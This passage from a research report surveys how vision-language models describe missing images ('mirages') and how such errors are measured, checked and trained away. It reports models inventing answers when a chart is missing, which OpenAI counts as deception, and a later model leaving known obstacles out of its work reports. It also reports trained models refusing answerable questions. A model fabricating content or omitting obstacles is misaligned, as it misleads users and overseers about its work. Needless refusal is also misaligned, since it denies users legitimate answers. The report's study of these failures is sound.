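The earlier document doesn't make this distinction, so the prompts may have changed and the rise from 9% to 34% is only a rough comparison. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were given the same test.

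OpenAI explains this as a conflict between two instructions. Suppose a user asks how many lines a chart contains and adds "Only output an integer", but the chart is missing. The model can follow the format and write "4", or it can break the format and explain that it has no chart. It can't do both, because there is no integer that means the chart is missing, and zero would mean that the chart has no lines. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 gave priority to the format.

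This can be only part of the explanation, as OpenAI acknowledges. The failure rate still rose by about 20 points under lenient rules, which gave the model room to mention the missing chart. Strict rules also don't force a model to invent an answer. GPT-5.1 failed no more often under strict rules than under lenient ones, so it must often have broken the format to say the chart was missing.

People usually demand a bare integer because another program will read the answer. If the model replies with a sentence, that program will probably stop with an error, and somebody will notice that the chart is missing. If the model replies "4", the number goes into a spreadsheet and looks like any other. A developer can give the model a way to report the missing chart by allowing one more output, such as the word "missing".

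Asadi and colleagues' benchmark tests had a similar conflict. Their instructions for the multiple-choice questions included "You MUST select exactly one answer", and they kept that line when they removed the images. The results are therefore a good measure of how well models can answer from the text alone, but a poor measure of how readily a model would answer as if it had an image. Phantom-0 measures this better because its questions are open-ended, so a model could always reply that it had received no image.

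OpenAI counts these failures as deception, which it defines as a response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. In real ChatGPT traffic, the overall rate of deception fell from 7.7% with GPT-5.1 Thinking to 1.6% with GPT-5.2 Thinking, even though the missing-image results got worse. Both can be true because the CharXiv figures apply only when an image is missing, which is presumably rare, while the traffic figures cover all kinds of conversations.

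### Newer models and other kinds of missing input

Later results from OpenAI mostly concern missing things other than images. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that in a test of health conversations, GPT-5.4 asked for further information much less often than GPT-5.2. This made its answers simpler when it already had enough information, but it did worse when something might be missing.

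For the GPT-6 models, OpenAI published a test in which a question would normally require a web search but the search tool is unavailable. A model fails if its final answer doesn't acknowledge that the tool is unavailable. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra at the highest reasoning setting. In a slightly updated version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol.

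This is a large improvement, but missing images still need their own test, because a model can get better at admitting one kind of gap and worse at admitting another. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the failure rate with broken browsing tools fell only from 9.4% to 9.1%, while the rate with missing images under strict rules more than doubled.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's safety report, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the next release, the two GPT-6.2 models, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives a missing file as an example of such an obstacle. Failing to mention a missing file differs from a mirage in that the model may not describe the file's contents. The result for the user is similar, though, because the answer gives no sign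 that part of the input never arrived.

Anthropic tests its Claude models for a broader version of this problem. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, separates factual hallucinations, which are false statements about the world, from input hallucinations, which concern what the model was given to work with. The missing-context test, which covers the second kind, uses requests that refer to something absent from the conversation, which could be an image, a document or a piece of code. Mythos Preview did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every measure of honesty. But a good score for missing context in general doesn't establish a low rate of mirages, because a model might reliably point out that a contract is missing and still describe an X-ray that nobody attached.

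## Checking an answer claim by claim against the image

Test scores show how often a model misdescribes pictures, but not which statements in a particular answer are wrong. One way to find out is to split the answer into separate claims and check each against the picture or another source. A person can do this by hand, and some AI systems do it automatically.

### The procedure

1. Split the answer into claims that can each be true or false separately. "A red car stands in the water" contains three: there is a car, it is red, and it stands in water.
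2. Sort the claims into visible content, outside knowledge, provenance (where, when and by whom the picture was made) and method (what the system did to reach its answer).
3. Test each claim against evidence of the right kind.
4. Label it supported, contradicted or undetermined.
5. Revise the answer. Keep supported claims, correct or remove contradicted ones, and either drop undetermined ones or say where they came from. Then check any claims that the revision added.

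Let *E*(*c*) be the evidence for a claim *c*. This is the image for visible content, a reliable reference for outside knowledge, a traced original or a landmark for provenance, and the record of tool calls for method. With ⊨ again meaning "gives enough evidence for", the label is

- supported if *E*(*c*) ⊨ *c*
- contradicted if *E*(*c*) ⊨ ¬*c*
- undetermined otherwise

A checker that can only answer yes or no has to guess whenever the evidence settles nothing, so it needs the third label.

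### The sentence about Dover Beach

The Google Lens overview of a beach video described "people gathered on Dover Beach, a pebble beach on the coast of England". Splitting it gives six claims:

| Claim | Kind | Test | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| People have gathered | Visible | Look for people in the still | Supported |
| They are on a beach | Visible | Look for sea and shoreline | Supported |
| The beach in the picture has pebbles | Visible | Zoom in on the ground | Contradicted, since it is sandy |
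| The beach is at Dover | Provenance | Find a landmark or trace the original video | Undetermined from the ground and the crowd alone |
| Dover's beaches are pebbly | Outside knowledge | Look up Dover | Supported, for most of them |
| Dover is on the coast of England | Outside knowledge | Look at a map | Supported |

The words "a pebble beach" produce two claims, and a checker that extracted only the one about Dover would approve the phrase.

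One claim can also change how likely another is to be true, which a checker that tests each claim in isolation would miss. For example, if most beaches at Dover have pebbles and this one is sandy, it is less likely to be Dover. If one in ten pictures of Dover's beaches shows sand, compared with seven in ten pictures of other beaches, then seeing sand divides the odds of Dover by seven.

Full Fact matched the shoreline to Calangute in Goa, which changes the label for the Dover claim to "contradicted". Full Fact said the location was "probably" Calangute, so the revised answer should read "A crowd on a sandy beach, probably Calangute in Goa." Without the shoreline match, the answer should say only "a crowd on a sandy beach".

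The procedure tests only what an answer contains. The overview didn't mention the "I ♥ Goa" T-shirts, so no claim in it would lead a checker to look at them. Similarly, an X-ray report that leaves out a tumour could pass every test.

### Tests for each kind of claim

Chen and colleagues divide errors about visible content into three levels, including objects and attributes, which call for different tests. The object level covers which objects are in the picture, how many there are and where they are. An object detector, a program that draws a box around each object of a named type, can check this by counting the boxes. The attribute level covers details such as colour, shape and direction, which a checker can test by enlarging the object and asking a narrow question about it.

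The scene level covers relations and events, such as one person handing a parcel to another. A close-up can leave out part of the evidence for these. Even for a single object, cropping helped models read misspelled signs but usually lowered their accuracy on pictures with unexpected content. Giving the checker both the close-up and the whole picture is therefore safer.

The best evidence of an image's provenance is an exact match to a dated original. An exact match shows the same moment, with the same people in the same positions, though it may be cropped or resized. A picture of a similar beach or damaged kitchen isn't enough.

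A picture can't have been made after its oldest copy was posted. The Air India video was on Instagram in May 2024, so it can't show the plane's crash in June 2025. But a picture may be much older than its oldest copy, and a photograph posted on the day of an earthquake may have been taken years earlier. Confirming when a picture was made usually takes a record from the photographer or news agency.

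Checking a claim about method requires a log written by the software that ran the tools. If an answer mentions a reverse image search, the log should contain a search that used the picture and a result that supports the conclusion. If a complete log has no such search, the claim is false. Without a log, most such claims remain undetermined, regardless of what the model's written reasoning contains. Copilot's claim to have extracted camera data can be judged false without a log because the screenshot had no camera data.

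### Woodpecker and MODE-RAG

Yin and colleagues published Woodpecker, an early system of this kind, in 2024. It needs no training and corrects a model's finished answer by asking questions about the picture.

*MODE-RAG* (Wei, Dai and colleagues, 2026) adapts Woodpecker to video and retrieved text. A model first drafts an answer using the retrieved text. A language model turns the draft's claims about actions and events into questions, and a separate video model answers them from the frames, without the retrieved text. The language model then revises the draft to match those answers.

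Wei and colleagues' own system, MODE-RAG, starts checking before it writes. When a measure of the model's uncertainty is high, the system lists simple facts from the video, such as "the subject is stationary", and discards retrieved passages that conflict with them. It then works out which events could have led to the scene, writes an answer and checks it against those facts. If a conflict remains after several attempts, the system reports the contradiction in its answer.

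They tested five methods on 1,000 questions about videos. Each question came with misleading or unhelpful passages that another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, had written. DeepSeek-V3.2 also scored the answers, with up to five points for accuracy about the video and up to five for completeness. The table gives the total out of ten, separately for passages on a related subject and on an unrelated one:

| Method | Related passages | Unrelated passages | All |
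|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 4.31 | 4.50 | 4.40 |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares several answers | 3.00 | 2.83 | 2.92 |
| Woodpecker | 4.21 | 5.65 | 4.93 |
| Self-RAG, trained to assess retrieved text | 4.78 | 5.64 | 5.21 |
| MODE-RAG | 4.91 | 5.98 | 5.45 |

Checking helped, but the best system still scored little more than half the points. Woodpecker improved the answers only when the passages were unrelated to the video. With related passages, it did slightly worse than no check. This is discouraging because a false caption on a news picture is nearly always about something that resembles the picture.

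Woodpecker scored higher than MODE-RAG (5.24 points against 4.52) on passages that suggested a false cause for what the video showed. Wei and colleagues attribute this to MODE-RAG's tendency to answer that it had too little information, which lost it points for completeness. MODE-RAG took 26.2 seconds per question on average, compared with 18.5 without a check.

The scoring used machine-written descriptions of the videos as the correct answers, so an accurate answer could lose points if a description was wrong. Wei and colleagues also picked the 500 videos with the highest uncertainty and the 500 with the lowest, using the same measure that triggers MODE-RAG's intervention. Ordinary questions would include many with uncertainty between these extremes, where it is harder to determine whether to intervene.

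One example shows a gap in how MODE-RAG handles provenance. The video showed a person in a snowy forest, and the system retrieved three passages about water sports and one about snowboarding in the Swiss Alps. MODE-RAG discarded the water sports passages, then answered that the video was filmed in the Swiss Alps. The snowboarding passage fits the scene, but so would one about snowboarding in Japan, so the match is a reason to keep the passage but doesn't establish where the video was filmed.

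### Keeping the retrieved text from the checker

SelfCheckGPT's low score suggests that checking an answer against retrieved text is risky when that text is misleading. In Wei and colleagues' version, the model wrote several answers, the system picked the most common one, and a language model compared it with the retrieved passages. When the passages described the wrong scene, they influenced every answer and were then used to check them. The method scored 1.08 in that case, compared with 4.80 for no check. When the passages contained very little information, it scored 5.89, the best of the five methods. The methods differ in other ways, but this pattern suggests that the misleading text caused much of the drop.

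If the checker read the social media posts, it would find "Dover" in them and approve the Dover sentence. The answer and the check would agree because they had the same source. To check claims about visible content, the checker should therefore receive only the image and one claim at a time.

Even on its own, a claim can suggest an answer to the checker. The question "Is this a pebble beach?" repeats the false claim, and models often adopt a wrong answer just because a user states it. "What is the ground made of?" is more neutral. The checker answers "sand", and a separate step compares that with "pebbles".

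Claims about an image's provenance usually have to be checked against captions and web pages rather than the image itself. The checker should look for a source other than the one the answer used and confirm that it isn't a copy of the same post.

### Checkers that misread the picture

A checker given only the image and a claim can still misread the image. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture are not steaming. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, although only 316 of the questions came with an image. Extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with errors on text and symbols.

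The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. But a checker has to label every claim in an answer correctly. If it labels about 97% of claims correctly and its errors are independent, it has about a 74% chance (0.97¹⁰) of getting every claim right in a ten-claim answer.

Kelly and colleagues measured this kind of consistency. They asked each question six times. If *c* of the six answers are correct, the chance that four picked at random are all correct is

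C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. A model that is right five times out of six scores 5/15, or only a third. The questions also came in groups of four close variants, and the strictest measure requires four correct answers to every variant. The top five models averaged 85.8% on it.

Some of these failures would be easy to detect by asking the checker the same question more than once. If it counts four mugs on one try and five on the next, the claim about the number of mugs should be marked undetermined. Repeating the question doesn't help when the checker makes the same mistake every time.

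These rates don't apply to ordinary pictures, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. Individual people also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly even after the researchers removed those that fewer than three out of four people solved.

Using a different model as the checker helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Suppose each model misreads 5% of visible claims. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 25 claims in 10,000. If the checker instead misreads 40% of the claims that the first model got wrong, both will be wrong about 200.

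The evidence on whether models make the same errors is mixed. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed answers by cause, and 53% were failures of perception. When five or more models failed the same task, a median of 80% of them failed for the same cause. But the paper used only eleven causes, some as broad as missing a decisive visual cue, so models that failed for the same cause may have given different wrong answers. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), the eight models tested before the researchers added GPT-6 Astra all failed the same 461 of 2,876 perception questions (16%) on all three attempts.

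*HumanVQA* (2026) found much less overlap in models' errors on easy questions. Of 518 questions that at least 85% of people answered correctly, 261 were answered correctly by all eleven strong models, and only two were missed by nine or more. So for most of the easy questions that one model missed, another model would have had the right answer. A second model is probably most useful for checking simple visible claims, such as whether a beach is sandy, and less useful for details that are generally hard for current models.

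Choosing the checker by the type of claim may also help. GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities in *HumanSightBench*, but Qwen-3.8-Max did better on colour.

### Comparing answers with and without the image

Checking claims against the image can show that they are true, but not that the model got them from the image. A model may correctly guess a diagnosis from the question and invent a description of the image to match. To catch this, a system can ask the model the same question again at run time without the image and compare the two answers.

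O'Sullivan, Asadi and colleagues (2026), in *MARCUS*, a companion to the Stanford research on mirages, built such a system for heart tests. It has separate models for electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity), ultrasound and MRI, and a program that coordinates them. The project's documentation, AshleyLab's *MARCUS* (2026), describes a check with three steps:

1. The program rephrases the question three times and compares the model's answers.
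2. It asks the question without the image. If the model gives a similarly confident answer, the program flags a possible mirage.
3. It calculates a confidence score from how well the rephrased answers agree and how much the answer changes without the image. If the score is low, the system refuses to answer or adds a warning.

MARCUS correctly answered 87% to 91% of electrocardiogram questions, 67% to 86% of ultrasound questions and 85% to 88% of MRI questions. On cases that combined the tests, it scored 70%, compared with 22% to 28% for leading general-purpose models. AshleyLab reports a mirage rate of 0% for MARCUS, compared with about 38% for GPT-5 Thinking and 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think. According to Asadi and colleagues, the separate heart models produce mirages, but the check removes them without reducing diagnostic accuracy.

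The *MARCUS Evaluation Framework* describes the 0% mirage rate as "by design". It counts an answer as a mirage only if the answer reports a specific finding, the model reports a similar one without the image, and the patient doesn't have it. MARCUS suppresses answers that stay similar when the image is removed, so almost none can meet this definition.

The check misses false findings that appear only when the model has the image, for example when it misreads a real tracing. The published rate counts only positive findings, so it also leaves out false reassurance, such as an invented "normal".

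The check can also flag correct answers. If the correct answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes", a model that guesses at random without the image will also answer "yes" half the time. A patient's symptoms may also suggest the diagnosis that the tracing confirms. The documentation doesn't report how many correct answers the check withholds.

In a system that retrieves text, the result of the check depends on what the second run leaves out. If the program removes the beach picture but keeps the caption, the model will probably still answer "Dover", and the check will flag it. The flag shows only that the text was enough to produce the answer, and a correct caption would trigger it too. If the program also removes the caption, the answer will probably change, and "Dover" will pass as though it had come from the picture.

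*ECG Mirage* (2026) adds another comparison, in which the model receives an electrocardiogram from a patient with a different outcome. This tests whether the model uses what the image shows, because the presence of any image may change its answer. The paper uses the swap to evaluate models, but a running system could do the same. If the model still described a crowd at Dover when given a photograph of an empty car park, the description didn't come from the photograph.

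### Probes for mirage-like answers

Another approach is to look for signs of a mirage inside the model. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, on a model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing an input. Their main results cover two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B.

The researchers first labeled examples by asking each question with and without its image. They called the answer with the image mirage-like if both runs gave the same answer in similar words, and non-mirage if the model expressed uncertainty or declined to answer without the image. They left out cases where the model invented an answer without the image but gave a different one with it.

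The simplest probe calculates

p(mirage-like) = *σ*(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are learned weights, and *σ* converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. A second type of probe replaces *h* with the difference between the activations with the image and those without it.

On three benchmarks combined, the simple probes were right 59% to 74% of the time and the difference probes were right 77% to 92% of the time, depending on the model, the training examples and the part of the network.

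A classifier that used only the words of the answers served as a baseline. When the training examples were pairs with the same image and slightly reworded questions, it scored 52% for Qwen and 65% for Ovis. The simple probes scored 61% to 64% for Qwen and 72% to 74% for Ovis, so they detected something beyond the wording. With a larger, unpaired set of examples, the baseline beat the simple probes by 0.2 to 16 points in all but one comparison, so those probes may have picked up little more than the wording.

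The difference probes' higher scores are also less impressive than they look. An example counts as non-mirage if the model expressed doubt or declined to answer without the image. If the activations from that run reflect the doubt or refusal, the probe can recover the label from them, but a program could also get the label from the text of the two answers.

Accuracy also varied by question set. With paired training examples, the difference probes scored 88% to 97% on the radiology questions in VQA-RAD, but 71% to 83% on MedXpertQA. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirage, one in which the model forms something like a false image internally and another in which it answers from clues in the text. A single probe might struggle with a mixture of the two. They present this as a hypothesis, since they didn't test whether changing the activations changed the answers.

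The probes weren't tested on the cases that the researchers left out, and counting those cases as mirages lowered accuracy substantially. A probe also requires access to the model's activations, which users of commercial chatbots don't have. And a mirage-like answer may be true, so a probe can't replace checking the claims.

Even an accurate probe would raise many false alarms if mirages were rare. If 50 of 1,000 answers were mirages and a probe classified 90% of each kind of answer correctly, it would flag 45 mirages and 95 other answers, so only about a third of the flagged answers would be mirages. A flag is therefore a better reason to check an answer's claims than to delete the answer.

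## Filtering retrieved text and training models to decline

Claim-by-claim checks start after the model has written its answer. Developers can also act earlier by filtering unhelpful search results out of the model's input or by training the model to decline to answer when the picture doesn't support the question.

### Deciding whether to use the search results

MMA-RAG, which Du and colleagues built to prevent errors like the horehound answer, runs a reverse image search on Google, takes a screenshot of the results, and predicts whether adding the screenshot to the input will help. It therefore keeps or discards all the search results together, whereas the disease-agreement filter for X-ray reports kept or discarded each report separately.

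The model processes the question twice, first with the user's picture alone and then with the screenshot as well. From each run, the system saves two lists of the model's internal numbers, one for the images and one for the text. A small neural network uses the four lists to predict one of four outcomes:

1. The model will be wrong with or without the search results.
2. It will be right only with them.
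3. It will be right only without them.
4. It will be right either way.

A cautious version of the system uses the search results only when it predicts they will help. A liberal version uses them unless it predicts they will hurt. If the predictions were always correct, the two versions would be equally accurate, because they differ only when the search results have no effect on accuracy. In practice, the cautious version did better on OK-VQA, which mostly tests common sense and general knowledge. The liberal version did better on InfoSeek and Encyclopedic-VQA, which ask about particular species, landmarks and objects. A developer choosing between them therefore needs to know what kind of questions users will ask.

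Du and colleagues tested MMA-RAG with three open models. Each cell gives the accuracy when the system always used the search results, then the accuracy with MMA-RAG:

| Model | InfoSeek | OK-VQA | Encyclopedic-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 23.3%, 23.9% | 62.2%, 62.4% | 19.8%, 20.0% |
| Idefics2 | 17.2%, 20.3% | 56.7%, 60.1% | 14.1%, 14.6% |
| Idefics3 | 17.5%, 18.1% | 56.6%, 58.3% | 12.5%, 12.6% |

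Accuracy rose in all nine cases, but by less than one point in six. The smallest gain, 0.1 points on 3,345 questions, is about three extra correct answers. Du and colleagues suggest that search results rarely did harm where gains were small, which left little to fix. When the system instead decided whether to use search results by asking the model how likely its own answer was to be correct, it did worse in all nine cases than when it always used them.

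These datasets mostly test the system on lookalikes and irrelevant results, rather than on false captions beside exact copies of the picture, like the ones that probably led Google Lens to answer "Dover". The system might not detect these captions from its internal numbers, because the match looks correct.

### Using visual details to settle a conflict

In *CC-VQA*, Hong, Gu and colleagues (2026) keep the retrieved passages and use the picture to decide between them. If two articles about mushrooms lead to different answers, for example, the stem in the picture may show which article applies. The method needs no training and has five steps:

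1. The model writes down its own answer and background knowledge as a passage, so that it can compare them with the retrieved passages.
2. For each passage, it describes the visible features that connect the passage to the picture.
3. It summarizes the features behind the disagreement, and the system adds this summary to the input.
4. A separate program scores how relevant each sentence is to the question and the picture, and the system reduces the influence of the least relevant ones.
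5. As the model writes, the system blends the word probabilities based on the passages with those based on the model's own knowledge. The blend depends on how much the two conflict.

The fourth step changes the position numbers a language model uses to locate each token in the text. These normally rise by 1 per token, but in the least relevant sentences they rise by 0.5, so a 20-token sentence takes up 10 positions. The retrieved texts averaged 107 sentences, and for 90% of the questions the answer was in the most relevant quarter of the sentences.

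Compared with ordinary retrieval, CC-VQA raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 41.8% to 45.1% on InfoSeek and from 31.2% to 36.1% on Encyclopedic-VQA. In a test on 10,000 InfoSeek questions, the visual comparison in the first three steps contributed 1.9 points and the last two steps another 1.7. On OK-VQA, the method scored 78.8%, one point above a system that needed reinforcement learning.

Hong and colleagues also counted how often retrieval changed an answer. Compared with ordinary retrieval, CC-VQA reduced the share of newly wrong answers from 10.53% to 7.69% and raised the share of newly correct ones from 16.82% to 18.63%. The exact sizes are uncertain because, if both are shares of all the questions, ordinary retrieval produced a net gain of only 6.3 points, but the main results show a gain of 18.1 points on InfoSeek.

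CC-VQA answered only 66.5% of the questions correctly even when the researchers inserted the correct article among the retrieved texts, compared with 55.3% for ordinary retrieval.

The method can settle a conflict only if the passages mention something visible. In the flooded street example, it could reject the soldiers in the caption but not the name Port Ellery. The model also receives the passage and the picture together in the second step, so a misleading passage may influence how it describes the picture.

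### Why ordinary training permits mirages

When the picture is blank or belongs to another question, better use of retrieved text can't help. Fine-tuning on corrupted text can't help either, because it teaches a model to rely more on the picture. In these cases the model should abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying that the question can't be answered from the image.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* that ordinary training gives models little incentive to decline to answer. They use "mirage" for answers given without an image, as in Asadi and colleagues' tests, and also for answers that treat a blank or unrelated picture as the right one.

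Their argument starts with how much a model loses by ignoring pictures. Let H(*A* | *Q*) be the average uncertainty about the answer when the model has only the question, and H(*A* | *Q*, *V*) the uncertainty when it also has the picture. The best model that ignores pictures has a higher training loss than the best model that uses them, and the gap is

H(*A* | *Q*) − H(*A* | *Q*, *V*)

Suppose the picture always settles a yes-or-no question. If half the answers are "yes", ignoring the picture adds 1 bit per question to the model's training loss. If 90% are "yes", it adds only 0.47 bits, so training puts less than half as much pressure on the model to use the picture.

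The training data also contain no blank or mismatched pictures, so the loss doesn't depend on how the model responds to them. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model answers as if it had been shown the picture that the question makes most likely. People tend to collect images that show something notable, which might explain why Gemini 3 Pro's invented diagnoses leaned towards disease.

Ordinary training can make the problem much worse. In their experiments, further training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions paired only with the right pictures raised its mirage rate on blank and wrong pictures from 44.7% to 96.4%.

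### Contrasting pictures, then practising refusals

Ahmed and colleagues' method, TIDE, has two stages. The first trains only the projector, the part of the model that converts the visual encoder's output into a form the language model can use. The system compares each question with five sets of pictures, one right and four wrong, and gives each a similarity score *s*. The loss is

−log [exp(*s*₀/0.2) / (exp(*s*₀/0.2) + … + exp(*s*₄/0.2))]

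where *s*₀ is the score of the right set. The fraction in brackets is the probability assigned to that set. If the right set scores 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, the probability is 65%. If all five score the same, it is 20%, so the model can lower the loss only by telling the pictures apart.

The second stage trains the language model to answer or decline. Each question appears four times: with the right picture, a black one, a wrong one from the same domain (such as another patient's chest X-ray), and a wrong one from a different domain. The model learns to give the answer when shown the right picture and to write "I can't answer this question from this image because it is blank" when shown the black one. For either wrong picture, it learns to reply that the image doesn't show what the question is about.

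The second stage accounts for most of the reduction in mirages. On a smaller set of development questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a mirage rate of 6.1% after the second stage alone, compared with 6.0% and 13.9% in two runs with both stages. The first stage alone raised the rate on the main test from 45.0% to 72.6%. Ahmed and colleagues prove that a related loss rules out models that ignore pictures, but the proof doesn't cover the similarity score they used. When they trained with the loss from the proof, the mirage rate stayed near its original level.

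The model also has to be trained on the right kind of refusal examples. When these were unanswerable questions about valid pictures, the mirage rate was still 77.3%. When they were black pictures only, the model stopped answering questions about black pictures but still produced mirages for 91.6% of wrong pictures. Training on wrong pictures picked at random worked as well as training on carefully chosen ones.

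### Results on blank and wrong pictures

The main test had 1,000 new questions from ten domains, including X-rays, documents and video frames, each with the same four kinds of picture. Ahmed and colleagues trained ten open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters in 15 runs, repeating some models from different random starting points. Before training, the models' mirage rates on blank and wrong pictures ranged from 45.0% to 88.2%. The rate fell in every run, and after training it ranged from 2.9% to 18.1%.

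The averages for four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B show where the remaining errors are:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mirages, blank picture | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Mirages, wrong picture from a different domain | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Mirages, wrong picture from the same domain | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Needless refusals, right picture | 2.6% | 14.8% |

A model can recognize a black rectangle, or a street scene in place of an X-ray, without relying much on the question. To reject another patient's X-ray, it has to detect that the particular thing in the question is missing from the image. A hospital might create this kind of mismatch by misrouting a scan, and the trained model still produced a mirage in almost a quarter of such cases.

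The true mirage rates are probably lower, both before and after training. GPT-5.5 judged the answers using a description of the picture that the model had received. Only about 60% of the answers it called mirages were mirages according to human labels.

The improvement carried over to MMStar, a benchmark that wasn't part of the training, where the mirage rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2% and accuracy on the right pictures stayed at about 57%. On HallusionBench, which tests whether models misinterpret valid pictures, accuracy barely changed, from 56.2% to 56.7%. So a model can learn to decline without getting better at reading the pictures it accepts.

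### What needless refusals cost

The rate of needless refusals varied widely between runs of the same model, from 3.5% to 25.0% across the four Qwen2.5-VL-7B runs. The runs with the fewest mirages had the most refusals. On questions that came with the right picture, one run of InternVL3-8B refused 44.3% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

Developers can adjust this balance after training. Ahmed and colleagues lowered the score of the word that starts a refusal, which reduced needless refusals in one Qwen run from 29.2% to 10.0%, while its mirage rate rose from 6.0% to 10.3%.

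Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on the right pictures held up fairly well after training, at 45.7% to 52.6% compared with 47.0% before. But practice on similar questions raises accuracy by itself. On the development questions, training with only the right pictures raised accuracy from 49.0% to 56.2%, while training that also included the refusal examples raised it to 51.8%. Learning to decline therefore reduced the gain by about four points.

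Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the input is bad. Take 10,000 questions and the average Qwen figures, and suppose the bad inputs are divided equally among the three kinds. Training lowers the mirage rate on them from 45.0% to 9.4% and raises needless refusals on the rest by 12.2 points. If the model would have answered 47% of the needlessly refused questions correctly, the result is:

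| | 1% of inputs are bad | 20% of inputs are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated answers avoided | 36 | 712 |
| Extra needless refusals | 1,208 | 976 |
| Good answers lost through them | About 570 | About 460 |

At the lower rate, the model loses about 16 good answers for each fabricated one it avoids. At the higher rate, it avoids more fabricated answers than it loses good ones. The two numbers are equal when about 14% of inputs are bad. The example doesn't count any improvement in the answers the model still gives.

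The benefit of training also depends on the kind of bad input. If every bad input were a wrong picture from the same domain, training would prevent only 13 fabricated answers at the lower rate and 262 at the higher one. In both cases, more good answers would be lost than fabricated ones prevented. If the bad inputs were all missing or black pictures, ordinary software could detect them before the model ran, without rejecting any valid pictures.

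These counts give a lost answer and a fabricated one equal weight, although the fabricated one is often worse. Someone who receives a refusal can upload the picture again or ask a doctor, but someone who receives an invented diagnosis may not know that anything went wrong. Accepting 16 refusals to avoid one fabricated answer may be reasonable in a medical system, but it probably isn't in an app that identifies garden plants.

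A developer can also leave the model unchanged and block answers when a separate program finds a poor match between the question and the picture. On the development questions, the best such filter matched one trained run's mirage rate of 6.0%, with fewer needless refusals (25.8% compared with 29.2%). But when the right picture was provided, the trained model answered 45.4% of questions correctly, compared with 38.4% for the filtered one. Simply instructing the model to abstain when necessary gave a mirage rate of 7.0% but a needless refusal rate of 38.0%.

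### Invented descriptions as negative examples

Another kind of training uses invented descriptions as examples of what a model should not write. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) developed one such method, C3PO, in *Seeing Through the Chain* for models that reason before answering. They had found that these models gave less attention to visual tokens than a similar model without reasoning, and often hallucinated more.

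C3PO first trains the model on slightly shortened versions of its own reasoning. It then uses preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses to the same question and picture. A stronger model produces the better responses by correcting the original reasoning using the picture and the known answer. The worse responses are the model's uncorrected output, its output when random masks hide 30% of the picture, and its output when prompted to rely on its expectations and partly ignore the picture.

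For each pair, the main part of the loss is

−log *σ*(*β* [log (p(better) / p₀(better)) − log (p(worse) / p₀(worse))])

Here p₀ is the probability under a fixed reference model, *σ* again gives a value between 0 and 1, and *β* sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls when training makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one.

Fang and colleagues tested five models on captions for 300 photographs, using Rohrbach and colleagues' 2018 measure of object hallucination. Before training, 36.7% to 44.0% of the captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the photograph, and afterwards 35.0% to 40.0% did. Orsta-R1 improved the most, from 40.7% to 35.3%. When the researchers trained it without the deliberately induced descriptions, its rate was 37.0%, a difference of about five captions in 300.

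This is a much smaller improvement than TIDE's, but the two methods address different errors. C3PO always trains the model with the full picture and treats an answer as the better response, even when the worse response came from a masked picture. The model therefore learns to describe a valid picture more accurately, but gets no practice in declining when the picture is missing or wrong. TIDE provides that practice, but its HallusionBench result suggests that it does little to reduce errors about valid pictures. A system that faces both problems would probably need both kinds of training.

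### Developers' written standards

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models asks Claude to acknowledge, when relevant, that it is uncertain or doesn't know, and to express neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also calls deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy or placate people "epistemic cowardice", and says Claude should never treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe. Both mirages and needless refusals fall short of these standards.

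OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, likewise asks them to clarify uncertainty when needed and be forthright about their knowledge, confidence and actions. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". A question about a chart the model never received has an unsupported premise, because it assumes the model has the chart.

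A fixed output format can conflict with these standards. If a prompt demands only an integer read from a chart that is missing, no integer would be an honest answer. The format causes no such conflict in one of the Model Spec's examples, where a user asks a moral question and demands only "Yes" or "No". The approved response is a bare "Yes", which is an honest answer.

The Model Spec allows explicit instructions, but not implicit ones, to override its rule against misleading people. "Only output an integer" doesn't explicitly permit an invented number, so the rule seems to favour breaking the format. Another example, in which a developer requires metric units and a user asks for a distance in miles, supports this reading. The approved response briefly mentions that it can't use miles, then gives the distance in kilometres. In OpenAI's missing-image test, however, GPT-5.2 usually kept to the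 format and invented an answer.

Training to decline may reduce this conflict. When Ahmed and colleagues added an instruction to answer directly, the mirage rate of the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B doubled from 44.7% to 89.9%, while a trained version's rose only from 13.9% to 15.6%. However, a model can still refuse under that instruction, so the result may not hold for a format that accepts only a number.
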